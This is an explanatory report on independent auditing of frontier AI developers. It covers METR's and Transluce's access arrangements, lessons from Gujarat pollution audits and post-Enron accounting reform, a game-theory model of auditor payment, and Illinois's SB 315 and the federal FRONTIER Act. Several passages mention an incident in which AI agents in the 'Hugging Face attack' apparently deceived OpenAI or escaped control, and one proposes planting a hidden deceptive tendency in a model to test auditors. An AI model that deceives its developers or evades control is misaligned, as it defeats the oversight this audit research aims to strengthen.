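Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. They work for the government, a bank can neither choose them nor turn them away, and their agencies can order it to change its practices. METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and no law obliges the company to keep METR there or to act on its findings. Amodei has since written a second essay, which Mowshowitz's *AI #197* describes as a five-part plan for what AI laws should include.

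Unlike a bank examiner, METR has the advantage of being able to publish. Regulators generally keep examination reports on individual banks confidential and rely on their legal powers to get problems fixed. METR has no such powers, so its influence depends mostly on what it can tell the public. Redaction rights therefore matter more in AI than in banking.

Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. He argues that six people with an employee's access will also have as much to read as an employee, and will spend most of their time keeping up. Krell still prefers the agreement to having none. John Strand, who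 owns another security company, welcomed it as exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

The numbers support one of Krell's points, that evaluators have to choose what to look at because no realistic increase in staff would let them read everything. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after its own testing incidents. If six people each worked 40 hours a week for 48 weeks a year and read one transcript a minute, they would need almost 700 years to read them all, and 600 people would still need about seven years.

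Random sampling is a good way to find common problems but a bad way to find rare ones. If one transcript in 10,000 shows a serious incident, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including one. Evaluators would need to sample about 30,000 transcripts to raise that chance to 95%.

AI can help them search, but it makes mistakes, as the reviewers of the Hugging Face attack found. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that their AI agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", Mother Jones reports.

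Evaluators can also narrow their search by talking to employees, some of whom already know where the problems are. A single conversation might direct an evaluator to the right week of records. Open access to staff therefore matters even more to a small team than to a large one, and Anthropic's terms for that access are considerably better than OpenAI's.

Apollo and METR each have six people inside a developer, but METR's team will have much more to examine. Apollo's team at OpenAI is there for one subject, while METR's team at Anthropic is there for the company's risks, incidents and safety practices in general. METR has broader access, but a favorable report from its team would mean less if it didn't explain which areas they had left out.

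### Payment and the choice of evaluator

Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Transluce still depends on OpenAI, which provides access, covers the computing costs, and supplies devices and workspace.

With its $71 million in commitments, METR should find it easier to refuse bad terms than an organization that depends on testing fees.

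OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. He thinks Goodfire's new arrangement with OpenAI looks much like contract work. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, and OpenAI has good reason to want it, since the findings go mainly to its own researchers. But the public has less reason to treat it as an independent check.

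Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who comes in, which experts told Reuters raises concerns about independence. OpenAI must also approve individual Transluce employees, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible reasons to reject someone, but they could also be a pretext for excluding a capable critic. Transluce has promised to report refused requests for access, but that promise doesn't cover people OpenAI rejects.

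## What happens when the company chooses and pays its auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and developers pay commercial firms for some of their testing. Companies in other industries also commonly choose and pay their auditors. An auditor who wants a client's business next year has a reason to be lenient, but outsiders rarely know what an honest report would have contained. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues checked auditors' reports by measuring the factories' pollution again.

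### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired an audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify any auditor that filed false reports.

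Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out. At such low prices, many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for new rules in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old system. Because the selection was random, later differences between the groups are good evidence of what the rules did.

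| | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The plant chose its auditor | The researchers assigned an auditor at random |
| Pay | The plant paid whatever price it had negotiated | A central fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Checking | Very little | Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter |

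Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Most of those auditors had been reporting what their clients wanted. They reported airborne particles above the legal limit at 7% of plants, while the repeat measurements found 59% above it. Of the auditors' particle readings, 73% were just under the limit, at 75–100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. An auditor who invents a reading has reason to put it just under the limit, because the plant then passes without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

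The new rules reduced these false readings by about 80%, but auditors still reported too many particle readings just under the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of that gap. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings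 within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was also too small to distinguish from chance.

The dirtiest plants made most of the reduction in pollution, and they risked the heaviest penalties from an honest report. The regulator used its harshest measures (closure warnings and cutting off the electricity) in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over. Better audits seem to have reduced pollution because a regulator was ready to act on them. If nobody can act on an AI audit, making it more accurate may not make the developer more careful.

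### Why the design cannot say which change worked

The new scheme combined random assignment of auditors, the central fund, the checks and the bonus at every plant it covered, and 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. Nobody knows how much each part contributed to the 80% reduction.

Central payment, independent assignment and checks on the auditor's work probably depend on one another. If a central fund pays but the plant still chooses, the plant can pick a lenient auditor. If someone else assigns the auditor but nobody checks the work, the auditor can invent the readings and keep the fee, or take a bribe. Checks are also less effective when plants hire their own auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business.

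Some evidence suggests that the bonus had an effect on its own. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But everyone in the scheme became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year could explain the jump. Copying only one part of the scheme for AI, such as the central fund, can't be counted on to produce the same result.

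Gujarat's regulator later made much of the scheme permanent. Its new guidelines require random assignment of auditors and checks on their work, according to *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, a press release from J-PAL, the research network behind the study. Auditors also receive a fee set in advance, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, published by 3ie, which supported the research.

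India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since put random assignment of auditors into national rules. Those rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, and one clause mentions audits assigned by a project's own developer, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Adoption shows the scheme is politically possible but doesn't show that its results last. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the checkers might start colluding with the auditors.

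### Financial audit after Enron

The American energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, such as consulting. An Andersen partner who rejected Enron's accounts would have put $52 million a year at risk.

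Andersen, which collapsed in 2002, also had a reputation to protect, and thousands of other clients who paid for its good name. That should have made it careful, but the partners who dealt with Enron had much more to lose from offending it than the firm as a whole did.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that year. The act made four important changes for companies listed on American stock exchanges:

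- Auditors may no longer sell most consulting and bookkeeping services to the companies they audit.
- A committee of independent directors hires the auditor and sets its pay, instead of the managers who prepared the accounts.
- The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years.
- A new nonprofit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), oversees the auditors.

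Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly. Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not adopt the idea.

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff. They check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion and examine how the firm controls the quality of its work. Unlike the checks in Gujarat, where a second team measured the pollution again, PCAOB inspections review the auditor's work without repeating the audit.

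The PCAOB reported that in 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest firms, the figure was 20% in 2024. An auditor can approve correct accounts on weak evidence, so these figures don't measure how many accounts were wrong. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors choose many audits that look risky. No comparable inspections took place before 2002, so the figures can't show how much the reform helped. They do show that auditors often gather too little evidence even when they have detailed standards and know an inspector may read their files.

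The client still pays, partly because nobody else is well placed to. A large company has many thousands of investors who benefit from the audit, but each would rather let the others pay. When the company pays, all its shareholders share the cost. Assigning auditors would also be harder than it was in Gujarat, where a pollution auditor could measure a plant's emissions in a day. A financial auditor needs a long time to learn a large company's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that an assignment might have to last more than a year.

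The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies. That fee funds the oversight of auditors, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve its standards. They also recommend standard contract terms, to stop developers from shopping for a favorable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

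### Why a reward for catching unsafe behavior can fail

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, to test a way of correcting lenient auditors, which is to pay them for each unsafe company they catch. In its model, this reward can prevent a market for good AI audits from forming.

The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and the law requires every company to have an auditor. Events happen in this order:

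1. Each auditor decides whether to invest in good tests. A thorough auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and earns one unit less than a superficial one, which never catches anybody.
2. Each company sees which kind of auditor it has, and then decides whether to develop its AI safely. Cutting corners is faster but may cause a disaster.
3. If an auditor catches an unsafe company, that company has to slow down.
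4. The government pays the auditors, but it cannot tell the thorough ones from the superficial ones.

Auditors and companies then copy whichever of their peers are doing best. Bova compares two ways for the government to spend up to 1.2 units per company. With a bounty, the auditor gets the money only if it catches an unsafe company. With a refundable payment, which the paper calls a "vigilant incentive", every auditor gets the money but must return it if the government discovers an unsafe company that the auditor missed. The model's formulas give these average profits for an auditor:

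| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough auditor | Bounty, superficial auditor | Refundable payment, thorough auditor | Refundable payment, superficial auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The bounty fails because a company behaves safely when it knows that its auditor is thorough, so the auditor earns no bounty and loses one unit. The auditor then stops using the good tests, and the company goes back to behaving unsafely. A larger bounty doesn't solve this. With a bounty of 5 units, a thorough auditor would gain 2 units as long as every company was unsafe, but it would lose 1 once the companies adapted.

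The refundable payment works better because it rewards an auditor for keeping a company safe. But if companies become safe regardless of what the auditor does, superficial auditors earn more than thorough ones, so the quality of audits falls until unsafe behavior returns. Even thorough auditors lose money if companies are always unsafe.

The refundable payment also depends on the government finding out what auditors have missed. That would be difficult for a rare disaster or a well-hidden flaw, and a government that could easily find such problems would have less need of auditors. The model also leaves out bribery and the main problem in Gujarat, which was companies shopping around for a lenient auditor. The refundable payment did less good when Bova reduced the number of companies from 50 to 10, which matters because there are few frontier developers.

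The case against bounties is more convincing than the case for refundable payments, because it assumes only that good auditing deters unsafe behavior and that auditors get paid only when they find it. Bounties might also tempt auditors to exaggerate. The deterrence objection doesn't apply to developers' own bug bounties, since those developers want to fix the flaws and usually face no penalty for having them.

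Gujarat's bonus avoided this problem by rewarding auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements. An auditor could therefore earn the top rate as easily at a clean plant as at a dirty one.

### Four ways to pay for AI audits

| Source of money | Who would usually choose the auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee from the developer | The developer | Needs no new law or public money | A harsh report may cost the auditor its client |
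| Levy on the industry | An independent body | A developer can't reward leniency with more work | Needs a law and a body able to judge auditors' skill |
| Government payment | A public agency | No financial dependence on developers | Budgets and political interference |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator and the developer together | Can start at once | The developer can still refuse access |

A developer that pays a fee for each audit can save money by releasing a model without one, but a levy removes that saving. Suppose ten developers each need a $2 million audit every year, and a law makes them share the $20 million bill in proportion to their sales. Each developer owes its share whether or not it cooperates. It would still want to avoid delay and damaging findings, so the law would have to require the audit as well as the payment.

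If the government pays auditors, they can be just as independent of developers, but taxpayers then bear a cost that the developers created. An agency's budget may also shrink after an election, just when an auditor has learned how a developer works. A levy paid directly to an independent body is somewhat safer from such cuts, although a legislature can repeal it.

Philanthropic donors already fund some of the best-known evaluators, including some that refuse developers' money. With this funding, evaluators don't need a fee from the developer, but they still need an invitation, a dependence that affected even the unpaid reviewers of the Hugging Face attack. Donors can also have their own interests, for example if they own shares in AI companies.

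Some arrangements make client fees less harmful. In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to upfront payment for their ratings, according to Duflo and colleagues. An AI developer could likewise pay the whole fee before the work starts, under a contract of several years that it can't cancel because of an unwelcome finding. The auditor would still want the contract renewed, but it would face that pressure less often. An independent body could also choose the auditor, with the developer still paying.

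The best evidence supports funding audits through a levy, assigning auditors to companies, and adding independent checks, because that is closest to what worked in Gujarat. Nobody has tried this for frontier AI. The question of who pays will also arise for the private verifiers that the FRONTIER Act would license.

### Pollution, accounts and AI safety

The Gujarat scheme depended on being able to tell whether an audit was correct. The law limited particles to 150 milligrams per cubic meter of air, and two teams with the same equipment could check whether a plant had exceeded that limit. Accounting requires more judgment, for example about whether customers will pay their debts, but auditors still work from detailed rules.

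AI safety has no agreed limit of this kind. Two honest, careful evaluators may test the same model and disagree about whether it is safe enough to release. A bonus for matching a second opinion could then discourage auditors from reporting an unusual danger, because they would earn more by repeating the common view. The model may also change between the audit and the check.

Some of what an AI auditor reports is as easy to check as a pollution reading. A second team could establish whether the developer tested the version it released, whether a monitoring system was running on a given date, or whether a sample of tests gives the same results when repeated. Random checks and bonuses for accuracy could work for such facts. They are much less suitable for judgments that a risk is acceptable, because those first need an agreed standard.

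A checker could also measure an auditor's skill by planting a flaw. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, an independent body could ask a developer to train a model with a hidden tendency to deceive, and give it to several auditors. If only two of ten found it, a clean report from any of them would be weak evidence of safety. The test would work only if the planted flaw resembled flaws that arise by accident and the developer didn't tell the auditors about it.

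Random assignment would be harder to copy in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms doing fairly standard work in the first year of the experiment, whereas specialists in frontier AI are scarce, and many are expert in only one kind of risk. An independent body might find only two or three teams qualified to audit biological risks, and one of them might already work for the developer. The body could still choose among the rest, which would at least prevent the developer from choosing its own auditor.

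## The Illinois audit requirement and the state laws without one

In July 2026, Illinois passed the first American law that requires frontier developers to have yearly outside audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law lets each developer choose and pay its own auditor, the same arrangement that produced many false readings in Gujarat. California and New York also regulate frontier developers but don't require audits. Legislators in both states drafted an audit requirement and then dropped it.

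### What the Illinois law requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6. The act defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only large frontier developers need an audit, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

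Revenue is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. A developer that sells little, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., could train a very capable model and would not need an audit as long as its revenue stayed below the threshold.

A developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first counts as large, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may appear well after January 2028. Developers don't have to wait for an audit before releasing a model, which keeps the cost of delay, D, close to zero. But a dangerous model could be on sale for months before an auditor examines how the company prepared it.

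The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act, under which a large developer must:

- publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in one incident
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including summaries of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part
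- send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework
- redact published documents only for permitted reasons, such as trade secrets or national security.

The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out its safety policies. The duty to report serious incidents to the state is in a different section, so the audit need not cover it. The audit would cover incidents only by checking the developer's procedures for handling them, which the framework must describe.

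### How independent and well informed the auditor would be

The auditing firm must have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither the firm nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's results.

These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest. But the Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm could sell consulting to a developer it audits, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron. The report must disclose individual auditors' conflicts, but the Act does not expressly ban them. Illinois also adopted none of the four changes that together improved audits in Gujarat. It charges large developers a share of the state's costs of administering the law, but that money doesn't pay for audits.

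Although a developer can't pay extra for a favorable report, it can hire a different auditor the next year. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or tests of the models. An auditor could argue that assessing internal controls requires talking to employees, but the Act names no one to settle such a dispute.

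The Act protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not include auditors among those recipients. After the October dismissals at OpenAI, employees may therefore hesitate to speak to an auditor, even if some other law would protect them.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as it can without revealing the redacted information. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the state's Attorney General also receive a redacted copy. They can request further access, but that is also "with redactions". The state may therefore see no more than the public does, unless it obtains the full report another way, such as through a lawsuit. California's government, by contrast, has proposed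 that auditors give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions. The Illinois Act gives auditors no such right and lets developers impose confidentiality terms. The following year's auditor could, however, check whether the redactions were justified, because the redaction rules are part of Section 10.

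The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer violates the Act if it skips the audit or breaks its own framework. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. The maximum first penalty is about the estimated price of an AAL-2 audit, so skipping one year might cost a developer no more than a thorough audit. Skipping every year would cost more, and it would be hard to hide because the report has to be public.

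An unfavorable report gives the Attorney General evidence that the company broke its own rules, though it does not automatically bring a penalty or stop a release. That evidence raises K and gives the developer a reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

### A weak framework can still pass

The audit is "relatively modest", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), because it checks whether a developer follows its published framework and not whether the safeguards in that framework are adequate. Here are three invented promises that a developer might make about outside testing:

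| Promise in the framework | What the auditor can establish | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Two outside teams will test each new model for four weeks before release | Whether contracts, dates and test records match the promise | A real pass or a real fail |
| The company may consult outside experts where appropriate | Very little | Almost impossible to fail |
| One outside team will test each new model for one day | Whether the test took place | An easy pass |

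The second promise is too vague to audit, and the NYU center found similar wording in frameworks that developers have published. The third is clear but inadequate, so clearer writing would solve only part of the problem.

The Illinois text gives some protection against an empty framework. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, so a general statement of intentions might not qualify. The framework must also cover ten topics, including the use of third parties and the security of unreleased weights, and an auditor could report a missing topic as a violation.

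But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The developer sets its own threshold for when a model becomes dangerous and decides what to do when a model reaches it. An auditor who thought the threshold was far too high would have no standard in the Act to measure it against.

The rule on misleading statements helps somewhat. If a developer had one day of outside testing but told customers that independent experts had examined the model thoroughly, the auditor could report a likely violation. But a developer that was honest about its weak testing would break no rule.

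A developer can also weaken its framework later. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but nobody has to approve the justification. This law would still have allowed Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause development, since Anthropic announced the change openly.

The penalties may even encourage weaker promises. A developer that promises four weeks of outside testing and allows three could owe up to $1 million, while one that promises only "appropriate" testing would owe nothing. Audits make a broken promise more likely to be discovered, which gives a cautious lawyer more reason to delete the four-week commitment. Rivals, journalists and customers can see that it was deleted, though not all of them will care.

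An earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506, had a partial remedy. It would have required auditors to identify passages too unclear for them to tell whether the developer had complied, according to *AI Audits*, a memo comparing bills from 2025. SB 315 does not explicitly require this, but auditors could still raise the problem in their recommendations. The NYU center suggests that the state issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

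Inadequate promises need a different remedy, a minimum standard that someone other than the developer sets. The NYU center urges other states to adopt one. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards. The legislature has not acted on them.

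Experts still disagree about how to measure AI safety, so a standard written now could be wrong or soon out of date. That is a fair reason to start by checking whether developers keep their own promises. If the promises were specific, these checks would also have caught some past failures, such as a company promising outside tests and then quietly not arranging them.

### Disclosure without an audit in California and New York

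California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and risk assessments and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. Developers must also disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, as Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* explains. A developer that used none can apparently comply by saying so.

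New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the amended act follows the same template as California's law. Dunne (2026) reports that it also adds a state oversight office. The law firm Akerman found no clear mechanism in either state for verifying that a developer follows its own framework.

SB 53 makes it illegal for a California developer to break its published commitments, so it is stronger than the voluntary promises of 2023. But violations are hard to detect. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. A company that skipped half of its promised tests could go unnoticed unless someone inside it spoke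 up.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) view SB 53 more favorably in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They write that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies power to verify what the companies claim. Both descriptions of the law can be right, because government bodies can have the power to investigate companies without routinely checking them.

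The Carnegie report, published a year after the law passed, concludes that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also treats some basic questions as unsettled, including how detailed a framework should be. The law had been in force for only ten months by then, too short a time to show whether disclosure alone makes developers more careful.

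Disclosure also depends on a developer noticing its own problems. OpenAI and Anthropic were both slow to notice incidents in their own tests in 2026, and Anthropic found one only while preparing for METR's review.

Developers may also be able to decide that an incident doesn't count. The three states define such incidents almost identically, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Under the Illinois text, losing control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI would make that judgment first. California's November recommendations would widen the reporting rules and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, CalMatters reports.

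*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, defends mandatory disclosure as the right place to start because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That argument is stronger against minimum safety standards than against the Illinois audit, which checks a company against its own promises. The audit sets no fixed technical rules, and its criteria change whenever the company updates its framework.

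### How earlier audit provisions disappeared

Legislators in California and New York had tried to include audits several times:

| Bill | Audit provision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Annual third-party audits | Governor Newsom vetoed the bill |
| California SB 53, earlier drafts (2025) | Annual independent audits from 2030 | Legislators removed the provision |
| New York RAISE Act, earlier draft (2025) | Annual audit, with a review of internal controls and a signed certification by the lead auditor | Legislators removed the provision |
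| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Annual audits from 2028, with both of the New York draft's features | Became law |

Besides audits, SB 1047 would have imposed much heavier duties. According to Lawfare, it would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and made them liable for catastrophic harms. Newsom argued that the bill would restrict all uses of frontier AI alike and did not fit the pace of technological change. Neither objection was specifically about audits, so the veto is weak evidence of whether he would have accepted an audit requirement on its own.

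SB 53, the narrower bill that followed, contained an audit provision until legislators dropped it in September 2025. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that they made this and other changes "to address opposition concerns". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

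Accounts differ on when New York dropped its audit requirement. The NYU center writes that the state initially passed the requirement and removed it after months of negotiation in which industry had a lot of influence. *AI Audits* places the removal earlier, between drafts A6453-A and A6453-B.

It is unclear from the committee's phrase which concerns persuaded California's legislators. Four arguments recur in debates about audit laws, and the first is cost. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. Staff time and compliance with different rules in each state would add to that cost. *AI Audits* replies that a developer could put the evidence for several jurisdictions into one set of documents. Shared definitions make this easier.

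The same $1 million would be 10% of revenue for a company that earned $10 million. That is a good reason to exempt small companies, and SB 53 exempts them from its heavier duties. Legislators raised the law's revenue threshold to $500 million in the same round of changes that removed the audit, so the burden on small companies was no longer a good reason to remove it.

Trade secrets are a more serious concern. Illinois lets developers keep confidential material on their premises and redact it from the published report. These protections address much of the concern, but they also make the auditor's work harder and leave readers with less information to judge.

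The fourth argument is that the profession isn't ready. Three trade groups opposing SB 315, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, pointed out that AI safety has no certified auditors, established audit methods or accepted standards. The Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has yet agreed what those are for frontier AI.

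The NYU center replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage people to enter the field. Evaluators that now have no assurance of work next year could expect some every year. The number of people needed also looks manageable. If ten developers each needed six auditors for four months a year, the audits would take the equivalent of 20 full-time people, and the specialized workforce numbers a few hundred. Some of those people would have conflicts of interest that ruled them out, and others would be busy testing models.

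Auditors' readiness also depends on what they have to decide. Existing firms know how to check whether a company kept its promises, but judging whether its tests were good enough would require the standards that the trade groups say are missing. Limiting the audit to whether the company kept its promises makes the requirement workable by 2028, but it also lets weak frameworks pass.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, which suggests that the largest developers consider its costs bearable. Both already give outside evaluators access, so a law that makes large rivals pay for audits too could reduce the two companies' disadvantage. OpenAI has also endorsed the three states' shared approach as a foundation for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState. California has since passed SB 813 and AB 1405, which provide for auditing standards and a register of AI auditors.

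### Whether Washington will override the states

Congress can preempt state laws, either by replacing them with federal rules or by forbidding states to regulate a subject at all. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped the idea. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says the federal government has since "actively opposed" state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

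As of early December 2026, Congress did not appear likely to preempt the three laws soon. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin writes that people in Washington consider preemption "basically off the table" until the new Congress meets in January. He expects the new Congress to struggle to find the votes too, and considers a court challenge the bigger risk. This is thin evidence, because Wiblin is one commentator and supports stronger state laws. Federal bills that would require independent audits had not passed either, according to *United States*, a summary of the emerging rules by Tam, a lawyer.

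Illinois lets developers comply with federal rules instead of its own, but only if the federal rules include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires. Congress could still override the Illinois law with a weaker one. The new Congress will have almost a year to do so before the first Illinois audit is due to begin.

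## Licensed private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act and state schemes

Auditors in Illinois will be able to report that a developer broke its promises, but the state's law gives them no standard for judging whether those promises were good enough. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would leave that judgment to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to check developers against a public safety goal. California, Connecticut and Virginia have taken up weaker versions of this approach.

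### How a market for verifiers would work

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". In her version, developers must pay for oversight from private regulators, and governments license those regulators and hold them to account, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law and AI also published. The arrangement has four steps:

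1. The government sets a goal, such as keeping the chance that a model contributes to a mass killing below a certain level, but does not prescribe the tests.
2. Private organizations work out how to measure progress towards the goal, and apply for licenses.
3. Each developer obtains the approval of a licensed organization.
4. The government checks how well the verifiers do their work, and revokes the license of any that approve unsafe developers.

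Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less than the companies that build it and cannot rewrite a law each time the technology changes. A law written in 2023 might have prescribed questions to ask a chatbot but not covered agents that work alone for hours. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

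Licensing lets an agency judge a few verifiers' methods instead of every new model, but the agency would still need to tell good verifiers from bad ones, and licensing doesn't make that easier. CDT notes that even after much research, it remains notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives bill on July 23, 2026. It has three tiers of developer, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it:

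| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly compliance audit; register with the government |
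| Very large frontier developer | Over the same period, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain an IVO for continuing assessment |

The largest developers would therefore face two outside reviews. In the compliance audit, which closely resembles the one in Illinois, an auditor would check whether the developer followed its own framework. The IVO would assess the adequacy of the framework and of the company's governance, monitoring and response to the risks it finds. The government would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could no longer pass its compliance audit by promising very little.

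Because the two higher tiers have a revenue test, a company that spent $20 billion on AI but earned only $40 million in three years would need neither review. The official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if dangerous models became much cheaper to train, only Congress could extend the duties to the companies that trained them.

The bill has stricter rules on incidents than Illinois does. Any loss of control of a frontier model counts as an incident, even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within three days of learning enough about it.

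### What the IVO would have to decide

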